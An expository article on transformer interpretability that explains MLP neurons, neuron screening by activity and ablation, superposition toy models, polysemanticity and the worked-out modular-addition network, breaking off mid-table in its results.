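# Distributed and single-neuron mechanisms in small transformers: what screening neurons one by one can show

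## What a neuron is, and what it means to screen for one

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Tokens with higher logits are more probable. The network has layers of simple units called neurons between its input and output. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers that govern these neurons, so nobody knows in advance what any one of them does. Interpretability researchers try to find out which neurons produce a given behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing a plural verb after a plural subject.

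A common first step is to score every neuron separately and keep the ones with the highest scores. Whether this finds the mechanism depends on how many neurons contribute to it and whether some can substitute for others.

Small transformers suit this question because a researcher can feasibly test every neuron in them. The smallest have a single layer and learn one arithmetic task, such as adding two numbers and finding the remainder when the sum is divided by a third number. Five-layer language models trained on short children's stories are somewhat larger. GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, for a total of 36,864 neurons.

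### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A transformer carries a vector (a list of numbers) at each token position from the first layer to the last. In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 768 entries. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate and which does no processing of its own. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) part, which works on one position at a time. Both parts take their input from the stream and add their output back to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added.

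The neurons sit in the MLP part. If x is the residual stream vector at one position (after a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which the formula leaves out), the layer computes

MLP(x) = W_out · φ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The matrix W_in turns the 768 numbers into 3,072, and the activation function φ acts on each of these separately. ReLU, a simple choice for φ, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function with a similar shape. W_out then turns the 3,072 results back into 768 numbers. The terms b_in and b_out are constant offsets. A neuron is one of the 3,072 values after φ. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) also restricts the word to these values and uses "units" or "dimensions" everywhere else in the network.

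The formula becomes more useful when one writes it out neuron by neuron. Let r_i be row i of W_in and w_i column i of W_out. Neuron i has the activation

n_i = φ(r_i · x + b_i)

and the whole layer is

MLP(x) = n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + … + n_N w_N + b_out

So each neuron measures how strongly the stream points in the direction r_i and adds the fixed vector w_i to the stream in proportion to the result. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced the now common comparison with a memory, in which r_i is a key that matches certain inputs and w_i is the value that a match retrieves. The sum, biases included, holds whether or not one accepts this comparison, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same identity.

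In many recent models, including Llama and Gemma, a neuron has two reading vectors instead of one. It passes the result from one of them through the activation function, then multiplies it by the result from the other (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). Its activation can therefore be strongly negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its output vector. The layer's output is still a sum with one term per neuron.

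Neurons in the same layer do not affect one another at the same token position. Each computes its term of the sum from the same x, so removing one changes the layer's output by exactly that term. Ferrando and colleagues also use the sum to split each logit into contributions from the separate components, since the model obtains its logits by applying one more matrix to the final stream. For a neuron in the last layer, this direct contribution is its entire effect on the logits, apart from the final normalisation. A neuron in an earlier layer also changes what later layers receive, and those layers may amplify its effect, cancel it or make up for its absence.

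### Why the neurons are a natural place to look

Any vector can be described using many different sets of axes, or bases, and the axes a computer uses to store it may not mean anything. There is no theoretical reason to expect the residual stream's axes to be meaningful. If we rotated the stream arbitrarily and applied the opposite rotation inside every matrix that reads from it, the model would compute the same function with different coordinates.

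This trick fails for neurons because φ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the pre-activation values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the choice of axes affects the computation. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a privileged basis only encourages features (properties of the input that the network represents) to line up with neurons, and very often they do not.

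Two measurements suggest that the incentive has some effect in real models. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compared ordinary neurons with random mixtures of neurons. In each basis, the researchers took the 100 units whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without a given feature, and trained a classifier on each unit alone. Single neurons predicted the features better than single random mixtures did. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets were about 100 times smaller with neurons than with coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which has no activation function after it. They hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the difference. Llama 3.1 8B is about sixty times the size of GPT-2 Small, so the factor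 of 100 may not hold in the smaller model.

Some coordinates of the residual stream stand out, although in theory none should. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 stream coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer. The model did not depend on those particular coordinates, since randomly rotating it after training barely changed its performance, and models trained with random rotations built in learned just as well. The researchers tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the updates of each parameter separately. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears under plain gradient descent and can be reproduced in a 12-million-parameter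 model trained on simple stories. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, also find that individual stream coordinates keep much of their value from one layer to the next, although the stream is a running sum and would show some of this persistence in any basis. Stream coordinates are therefore not pure noise, but there is much less reason to interpret them individually than there is for neurons.

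Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Nanda and their co-workers expected the activation function to make MLP neurons easy to interpret, but reported in 2021 that they had mostly failed to form hypotheses about them, except for neurons very early in the model.

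### Four arrangements

Suppose a model has read "The parents" and must prefer "are" to "is". We measure success by the margin, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose also that the margin would be −5, a wrong answer, without the neurons responsible for agreement, and that these neurons together add 10, raising it to +5. They could do this in at least four ways.

A single neuron could contribute the whole margin of 10. This is a bottleneck neuron, and the behaviour fails without it. (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues use "bottleneck activation" for something else, a narrow vector, such as the residual stream, through which wider layers have to communicate.) A small set of five neurons could instead contribute 2 each, or a dense population of 500 could contribute 0.02 each. Finally, there could be redundant copies, where one neuron supplies the 10 and another, in a later layer, supplies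 it only if the first neuron's contribution is missing from the residual stream. Here is the margin under each arrangement when an experimenter removes or keeps some of the neurons.

| Arrangement | One neuron removed | All removed | Only one kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck neuron (1 × 10) | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| Small set (5 × 2) | +3 | −5 | −3 |
| Dense population (500 × 0.02) | +4.98 | −5 | −4.98 |
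| Redundant copies (either gives 10) | +5 | −5 | +5 |

The numbers are invented, and real networks will mix these patterns. Two redundant neurons can also both be active all the time, rather than one staying silent, and together supply more than the behaviour needs. In the table, removing any one neuron does next to nothing in either a dense population or a set of redundant copies, so people tend to call both mechanisms "distributed". But a single redundant copy can do the entire job, whereas a single member of the dense population can do almost none of it. With two copies, removing both destroys the behaviour, but in the dense population you would have to remove more than 250 neurons.

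The word "distributed" was already broad before anyone applied it to transformers. Neuroscientists have long argued about "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that fire only for one particular person or thing. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) defined a local representation as one computing element per entity, and a distributed one as a pattern over many elements in which each element helps to represent many entities. They thought distributed representations were compatible with the localisation of functions in the brain, since a distributed pattern can sit inside a localised module. In 1990 Smolensky formally defined superposition, in which the pattern for several things together is the sum of their separate patterns. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) revives this definition.

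This older debate is about how a network represents things, and even there "distributed" has several meanings. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) separates composition from superposition, using coloured shapes as an example. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one per combination. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a red square activates two of them. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off neurons have sixteen possible states, but then no single neuron stands for red or for square. These distinctions don't determine which neurons a behaviour depends on. A network might represent "plural" across many neurons and still route the choice of verb through one, or it might have a clean "plural" neuron that the choice of verb doesn't depend on.

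### Screening

Screening means scoring every neuron separately by some measure and keeping the highest scorers as candidates. Scoring neurons one by one is practical because there are far fewer single neurons than groups. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons but about 679 million pairs, and too many larger groups to search.

Some screens score neurons by their activity. The researcher collects inputs with and without some property, records each neuron's activations, and computes its selectivity, meaning how much more it responds to one class than to the other. The simplest score is the difference between the neuron's average activations on the two classes, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used to pick its 100 candidates. Activity screens take little compute, because the researcher can score every neuron from the same recorded activations.

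Activity screens measure only n_i, one of the two factors in the neuron's term in the sum. A very active neuron may have a tiny output vector w_i, or one pointing in a direction that makes no difference to the answer. Ye and colleagues correct for part of this in one of their variants by multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector. This still doesn't account for the vector's direction or for what later layers do with the output. In the local code of Olah's coloured-shapes example, no single neuron represents red, but a screen for red would still find four selective neurons (red square, red circle and so on), and a classifier that reads all four would detect red perfectly. Neither result would mean that the network has a feature for red. An activity screen would also tend to miss a redundant copy that stays silent while the other copy is working.

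The other family works by ablation, which means overwriting a neuron's activation, with zero or with its average, and running the model again. The score is the damage:

damage_i = m(intact model) − m(model with neuron i ablated)

where m is some measure of the behaviour, such as the margin between "are" and "is". For GPT-2 Small a full screen takes 36,864 such comparisons, each over a whole set of test inputs. Arora and colleagues use a cheaper approximation. They compare two contrasting inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and multiply the change in a neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which m responds to that activation. One of their methods needs only a single backward pass through the model per input to score all the neurons.

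Ablation gives stronger evidence than activity because it tests cause and effect, while activity shows only correlation. Its weakness is that it measures only what the model loses when one neuron is removed and all the others stay. In the first column of the table, the bottleneck neuron scores 10, each member of the small set 2, each member of the dense population 0.02, and each redundant copy 0. A researcher who keeps only the top-scoring neurons will find the bottleneck neuron and probably the small set, but will miss the dense population and the redundant copies.

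### Necessity, sufficiency and two scores for groups

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if ablating the set makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives ablating all the other neurons. Neither property implies the other. When a behaviour relies on three neurons in successive layers, each depending on the one before, every neuron is necessary but none is sufficient on its own. If the neurons are instead redundant copies, any one of them is sufficient, so none is necessary.

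"Fails" and "survives" are all-or-nothing, while most experiments produce something in between. Researchers therefore use graded versions. In the form that Arora and colleagues adopt from earlier work, with m averaged over the test inputs, the two scores for a set C are

Faithfulness(C) = [m(only C kept) − m(all ablated)] / [m(intact) − m(all ablated)]

Completeness(C) = [m(C ablated) − m(all ablated)] / [m(intact) − m(all ablated)]

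Faithfulness is the graded form of sufficiency, and a perfect set scores 1. Completeness corresponds to necessity and measures the share of the behaviour that remains after the set is removed. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and a perfect set scores 0. "All ablated" refers to all units of the kind under study, so an experiment on neurons can leave the attention layers running. Any large removal is likely to do some general damage, so a group result also needs a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to an equal number of neurons drawn at random from the same layers.

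Computing both scores can distinguish arrangements that single removals cannot. If the neurons' contributions simply add up, the rest must supply whatever C does not, so the two scores sum to exactly 1. One neuron from the small set of five has a faithfulness of 0.2 and a completeness of 0.8, and half of the dense population scores 0.5 on both. One redundant copy scores 1 on both, a total of 2, because it can produce the whole behaviour and the whole behaviour remains without it. In the chain of three neurons, where each is useless without the others, a single neuron scores 0 on both. A total well above 1 is therefore a sign of redundancy, and one well below 1 is a sign that the neurons work only in combination. Someone who reports only faithfulness could present one of two redundant copies as the complete mechanism.

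## How superposition spreads a mechanism over many neurons

Superposition is one reason training might produce a dense population, in which hundreds of neurons share a job that one neuron could do. If a network has more features than neurons and represents each feature as a direction across many neurons, then anything it does with a feature depends a little on each of those neurons. In a small enough model of this idea, we can calculate the exact effect of deleting a single neuron.

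### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues asked whether a network can hold more features than it has dimensions at all. Their model contains no text and no attention. It receives n numbers, x, compresses them into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and tries to restore the originals:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each input number is one feature. Column i of W is the direction v_i that feature i gets in the hidden layer, and the model reads the feature back by measuring how far h points in that same direction. For a single feature this comes to

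x′_i = ReLU(|v_i|² x_i + Σ (v_i · v_j) x_j + b_i)

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal. The sum is interference: if feature j is active and its direction overlaps with v_i, part of it leaks into the readout of feature i. Perpendicular directions would avoid this, but m dimensions have room for only m of them.

Elhage and colleagues varied the features' sparsity and importance. Sparsity, S, is the probability that a feature is zero in a given input; otherwise, the feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. Importance, I_i, is the weight on feature i's squared error in the training loss, Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)².

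One experiment used a model with 20 features and 5 hidden units, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the model always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same when the features were almost always active, but represented more than five as sparsity increased. With five features and two hidden units, the model gave each of the two most important features its own dimension when the features were dense. At 80% sparsity it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) replicates this work and fits 16 or 17 features into 5 dimensions and 41 to 46 into 20.

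*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves by hand a case with two features and one hidden unit, which shows why sparsity matters so much. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the unit stores only the first feature and the model always outputs 0 for the second, the expected squared error is p. The unit could instead store feature 1 minus feature 2. A positive value then means feature 1, a negative value means feature 2, and two ReLU readouts can recover either one when it occurs alone. Errors occur only when both features are active, because they cancel and the model outputs 0 for both. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 2, one for each feature, so the expected error is 2p². Sharing the unit is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

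The same reasoning applies to larger models. When S is close to 1, most inputs with any active features have only one. The ReLU deletes any negative interference in the other readouts, and a slightly negative b_i also deletes small positive interference, though it shrinks the signal a little. The remaining error comes from inputs with several active features. These inputs are rare when features are sparse, so the interference from representing extra features adds little to the average error.

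A feature's importance affects whether it has to share a dimension with other features. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study a related model in which one can calculate the best allocation of dimensions to features. The most important features get a dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between may share. Sharing helps only if the features have a kurtosis (the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square) above 3. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing helps only if p is below 1/3. If language models behave similarly, a screen should find dedicated neurons more often for common, important features than for rare ones.

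### Three features in two units

Triangles are among the arrangements that the toy models learned. Suppose three features share two hidden units, with directions 120 degrees apart and b = 0:

v_1 = (1, 0)

v_2 = (−1/2, √3/2)

v_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of these directions have an overlap of −1/2. If feature 1 alone is active with value 1, the three readouts before the ReLU are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. The model therefore recovers a single active feature perfectly. It fails if all three are equally active, because the three directions sum to zero and the hidden layer is the same as for an empty input.

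Now delete one unit by setting it to zero. Each cell below gives the readouts of features 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Only feature 1 active | Only feature 2 active | Only feature 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Unit 1 deleted | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 3/4, 0 | 0, 0, 3/4 |
| Unit 2 deleted | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 |

Deleting unit 1 removes feature 1 completely and reduces features 2 and 3 to 3/4. Deleting unit 2 leaves feature 1 intact and reduces features 2 and 3 to 1/4. It also makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable, because both produce the same pair of readouts.

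Each feature's own readout is the sum of its squared coordinates, and deleting a unit removes one of the squares. For feature 2, the squares are 1/4 and 3/4. The overlaps between features are also sums, and they lose a term too. Features 2 and 3 have an overlap of 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. Deleting unit 2 removes the −3/4 and leaves +1/4, which the ReLU lets through. Deleting a unit therefore weakens the signal and changes the interference.

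The features' own readouts fall by a total of 3/2 in both cases. Screening the units by average damage to these readouts would therefore give them equal scores, even though one unit is essential for feature 1 and the other has no effect on it.

With more units, a feature can depend less on each one. If a feature's direction has length 1 and is spread evenly over m units, each coordinate is 1/√m or −1/√m, so each square is 1/m, and deleting one unit removes 1/m of the readout. Deleting k of the units removes k/m. The loss from deleting one unit is 10% with ten units and about 0.03% with 3,072, the width of an MLP layer in GPT-2 Small.

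One can usually find many nearly perpendicular directions of this kind by picking random corners of a high-dimensional cube, as the interpretability researcher Lawrence Chan (2024) notes in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. In m dimensions, each coordinate of such a direction is either 1/√m or −1/√m. Two random corners in 3,072 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, so one other active feature causes little interference. If k others are active and their interference has the same sign, the total is about k/√m, so keeping it below a limit ε in the worst case takes roughly k²/ε² units. Shi and colleagues report that for any single linear readout that must handle every combination of active features, the number of units needed must grow nearly quadratically with the number of active features.

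An important limitation of the example is that its hidden units are linear. The model multiplies by W and then by Wᵀ, with no activation function in between, so rotating the three directions together doesn't change its output. After a quarter turn, feature 1 lies entirely on unit 2, and deleting unit 1 leaves it intact. Feature 1 therefore depends on a particular unit only because of an arbitrary choice of coordinates. These units are more like entries of the residual stream than MLP neurons. The example also covers only how a network stores features, whereas a mechanism must compute something from them as well.

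### Sharing the neurons that compute

Elhage and colleagues use the absolute value as their example of computation. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network that computed it separately for every feature would need two neurons per feature. They found that a layer with fewer neurons than inputs can still compute the absolute values of sparse features by using the same neurons for several of them, which they call computation in superposition. This led them to hypothesize that trained networks approximately simulate larger, sparser networks. Researchers have since created this situation deliberately by compressing a sparse layer into a dense one.

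*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes how a network could detect car wheels using two neurons that each respond to several objects. Neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later "car" neuron that responds only when A and B are both active will detect the wheel and ignore the other four objects when they appear alone. If A and B each output 1 when active and the car neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1), a wheel gives 1 and a cat ear alone gives 0. An image with both a cat ear and a dog nose also gives 1, but this false alarm does little harm if such images are rare.

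This arrangement breaks the 1/m rule. The wheel spreads evenly over two neurons, so deleting A should halve the readout, but the car neuron then computes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 and the whole response disappears. The rule holds only where the next stage adds up the contributions. If the next stage applies a threshold, losing a small part of the input can stop the output, and each of the two shared neurons is necessary.

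Computation can also spread over many neurons. Chan points to models by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024) that use small Boolean operations, which act on features that are either on or off. A simple construction in the same spirit has a layer of 3,072 neurons and 1,000 on-off features, with each feature connected to a random tenth of the neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies the ReLU, so it responds only when at least two of its features are on. Any two features share about 31 neurons (one hundredth of 3,072), and the average activation of those neurons indicates whether both features are on. The average is 1 if both are on and 0 if only one is. If one of them is on together with an unrelated feature, about 3 of the 31 neurons respond and the average is 0.1, which a small threshold would remove.

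Every one of the 499,500 pairs of features has a detector, even though there are only 3,072 neurons, provided that few features are on at once. Each detector is a small dense population of neurons, and removing one neuron takes away about 3% of the detector's output. Each neuron receives about 100 features, so it belongs to the detectors of nearly 5,000 pairs, and removing it weakens all of them by about 3%. Neurons have an activation function, unlike the hidden units of the triangle, so rotating the basis cannot undo this result.

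*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues that superposition helps a network to emulate circuits efficiently. Shi and colleagues describe a limit that Adler and Shavit (2024) derived for certain families of Boolean tasks. Under assumptions about its depth and parameters, a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m such tasks. Storing the results of d tasks takes a number of dimensions that grows only with log d. Computing the results therefore requires a much wider network than storing them does, although the limit is still far above one result per neuron.

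None of this shows how much a trained transformer relies on superposition. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what generalises from their toy models to real networks. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* that a model with a single narrow layer does not directly describe the input-output behaviour of a deep network. Chan suspects that the toy model is wrong in an important way, because its loss penalises even small amounts of positive interference, which a real network can presumably learn to ignore. The toy models do establish that ordinary training can produce superposition and that shared neurons can compute.

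### Three claims that people run together

A language model's neurons can respond to unrelated things without its features being in superposition, and its features can be in superposition without its mechanisms being dense populations of neurons. Each of the following cases is small enough to check by hand and has some of these three properties but not others.

| Case | Polysemantic units | Superposition | Dense population |
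|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features, rotated 45 degrees across two neurons | Yes | No | No |
| Two opposite features in one hidden unit | Yes | Yes | No |
| 500 neurons that all carry the same single feature | No | No | Yes |
| Detectors for 499,500 pairs in 3,072 neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features have the directions (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the features do not interfere and a rotation recovers each one exactly. They therefore define superposition by the features' directions rather than by the neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) likewise shows polysemantic neurons in a network with as many features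 as neurons, because the features do not line up with individual neurons.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

An activation function gives features a reason to line up with neurons, so one might expect the rotated case to be rare. Chan lists several ways in which it could arise regardless. Training may stop at a solution that works well but mixes features untidily. If two features usually occur together, one neuron may represent a blend of them. The computation itself may also call for a mixture. Multiplying two numbers is an example, since

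xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

Chan trained a four-neuron network to multiply x and y, and it learned an approximation of this formula. A neuron that measures x + y responds when either number is large, so it looks polysemantic to somebody who varies x and y separately. But there are only two features for four neurons, and one could equally call x + y and x − y the natural features, in which case the neuron has a single meaning.

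Features may also not be directions. *Polytope Lens* found that scaling up the activations in one layer of an image classifier can change the predicted label, for example from "cougar" to "fire screen". If direction alone determined the meaning, scaling should only have strengthened the representation of "cougar".

Chan concedes that he has no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and he thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. He cites an attempt to label the 307,000 neurons of a larger GPT-2 model, in which GPT-4's short explanations accounted for more than half the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%.

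*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows, mostly in simplified networks, that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own. Because training starts from random weights, some neurons respond slightly to two features from the beginning. Training then strengthens these initial responses. A penalty on activity, or noise in the neurons, encourages each feature to concentrate on a single neuron, and two features may concentrate on the same one. The paper calls this incidental polysemanticity.

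Two features could easily end up on the same neuron by chance. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron (4,950 possible pairs divided by 1,000). *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a corresponding mathematical result that a constant fraction of such collisions can produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, even when neurons outnumber features. A collision does the network no harm as long as the two features never appear in the same input, so the effect may be weaker in data where features often appear together.

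If polysemanticity is incidental, we should expect screening to show the opposite of what it shows for a dense population. A feature that has concentrated on one neuron may well have a bottleneck there, and the neuron is polysemantic only because another feature has a bottleneck there too. Removing the neuron would completely destroy two unrelated behaviours.

### Shared words that look like shared neurons

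A neuron can also appear polysemantic because of how researchers count meanings. Suppose it responds to "bank" in sentences about money and in sentences about rivers. Researchers who count these as two concepts will record overlap and attribute it to superposition, though the neuron may only be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much this matters.

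They took 407 nouns and verbs with several senses from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the dictionary sense of each word. They compared pairs of sentences in four conditions: same word and same sense, same word but different sense, different words with the same sense, and different words with different senses. For each pair, they recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the target word and calculated how similar the two patterns were. They did this in nine transformers, including GPT-2 Small, which ranged from BERT-base with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2-70B.

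If overlap came mainly from shared meaning, synonyms should produce more of it than one word in two senses. The opposite happened in all nine models. In LLaMA-2-70B, for instance, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words with the same sense. Ait Hou and Hwa express the gap as a ratio:

R = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

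R is above zero when the word contributes more than the meaning, and 1 when the word accounts for the whole range. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, as expected if the model gradually determines which sense applies.

The origin of the effect is less clear. Ait Hou and Hwa also calculated R from the token embeddings, the vectors a model starts with before any layer runs, and found values between 0.71 and 0.88. They conclude that the neurons do more than inherit the overlap from the embeddings. But their criterion for this was a higher R in the neurons than in the embeddings, and in GPT-2's later layers R is far lower in the neurons.

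The size of the bias depends on how one measures it. When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores to their sentences, about 57% of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron shared a word. They note that this figure doesn't apply to ordinary text, because they chose only words with several senses. After they corrected the scores, 6.5% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's layer 6 no longer counted as polysemantic, and the average over all layers was 10.4%. They consider this a conservative lower bound, because they corrected for only the 50 neurons most closely tied to each word. The study therefore gives a reason to distrust overlap as a measure of superposition, but it provides little evidence of how much superposition remains once the bias is removed.

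They also tested which neurons the model uses to tell a word's senses apart. For 53 words in GPT-2, they overwrote the activations of 142 neurons at a time with their averages and measured perplexity, which rises as the model predicts text less well. Overwriting neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. For neurons selective for the other sense, the figures were 0.55 and −0.10. Overwriting neurons that respond to both senses alike changed perplexity by −0.07 and 0.17. Overwriting a control group of random neurons changed it by −0.64 and −0.32, so only the 2.62 stands out clearly.

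A simple classifier could identify the word about equally well, with roughly 85% accuracy, from the sense-selective neurons, the sense-blind neurons or a random selection. Information about the word is therefore available throughout the layer. The signal was nevertheless concentrated in a small number of directions. Removing 20 directions from the activations, at most 1% of the dimensions, closed 37 to 51% of the gap between the two middle conditions, and removing 50 reversed the gap.

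### What it takes to get a dense population

Even if a layer holds its features in superposition, a behaviour that uses one of them could depend on a single unit. If one unit holds two opposite features, deleting it destroys both. In the triangle, feature 1 depends entirely on unit 1. Even a feature spread over thousands of neurons may depend mostly on one of them. If the feature's direction has length 1 and one coordinate is 0.9, that neuron supplies 81% of the readout.

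We can infer a dense population from superposition only if we know that the feature is spread fairly evenly over many neurons, that later layers add up the neurons' contributions without a threshold that a small loss could cross, and that the behaviour uses the feature. Shi and colleagues distinguish between showing that a feature can be recovered from activations, which a decoder can do, and showing that the network relies on it, which requires an intervention.

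Nor does a dense population imply superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* mentions the hypothesis that noise during training leads to redundant representations. One source of such noise is dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons at each training step. A network trained in this way has good reason to carry an important feature on many neurons at once, since any of them might be missing. If ten neurons each supply a tenth of a signal and do nothing else, removing one costs 10%, exactly as it would for a feature in superposition that spreads evenly over ten units. (If the surviving neurons can make up the loss, removing one may cost nothing, which is a separate problem for ablation.)

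Damage to one behaviour therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations, but damage to other behaviours can help. Removing a neuron from the pair-detecting layer slightly weakened nearly 5,000 detectors, whereas removing one of ten dedicated copies affects only the copied feature. Such side effects show that features share the neuron, but they do not prove superposition, because in the rotated case two features share neurons even though their directions do not overlap. Proving superposition would require recovering more features from a layer than it has dimensions. This is straightforward in a toy model, where the experimenter has chosen the features, but much harder in a language model, where researchers have to estimate both the features and their directions from the activations.

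## Small networks whose algorithm has been worked out

Researchers have worked out the algorithm that each of a few small transformers learned and what its neurons contribute. These networks are useful for judging neuron screens because we know what a good screen should find. The best-studied one adds two numbers using a dense population of neurons. In another, which solves Sudoku puzzles, one or two neurons determine whether the model commits to filling a particular cell.

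### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 113. The network reads two numbers from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 and 20 give 7. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network quickly memorised the training pairs but took about 10,000 passes through them to learn to solve the others, a delay called grokking.

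One way to add modulo 113 is to place the numbers evenly around a circle. Adding b then means moving b steps around it, and 113 steps lead back to the start. The network uses several such circles, each with its own frequency k. On the circle with frequency k, each step is an angle of w = 2πk/113, so the number a is at the angle wa.

The token embeddings supply the cosines and sines of wa and wb. The attention heads and neurons multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

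cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the output weights then compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

and add up the results for all the frequencies. Each cosine equals 1 at the correct answer, so the correct answer gets the highest logit.

One frequency would not be enough to single out the correct answer. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high has a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's. At k = 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.990, so adding the two cosines separates it from the correct answer. This network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and a weighted sum of their cosines explains 95% of the variance in its logits.

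### Many neurons, few frequencies

Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation with a formula containing only the cosines and sines of a and b at a single frequency, and products of two of these. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the formula explained over 85% of the variance. The output weights of each of these neurons also consisted almost entirely of the neuron's own frequency. The neurons therefore fall into five groups, one per frequency, with 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14.

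The researchers then replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the values from the formulas. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by only 3%, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

Five frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, give ten directions in the space of neuron activations. Nanda and colleagues tested whether these directions are sufficient and necessary, and they also removed frequencies directly from the logits.

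| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neuron activations | 5.27 |
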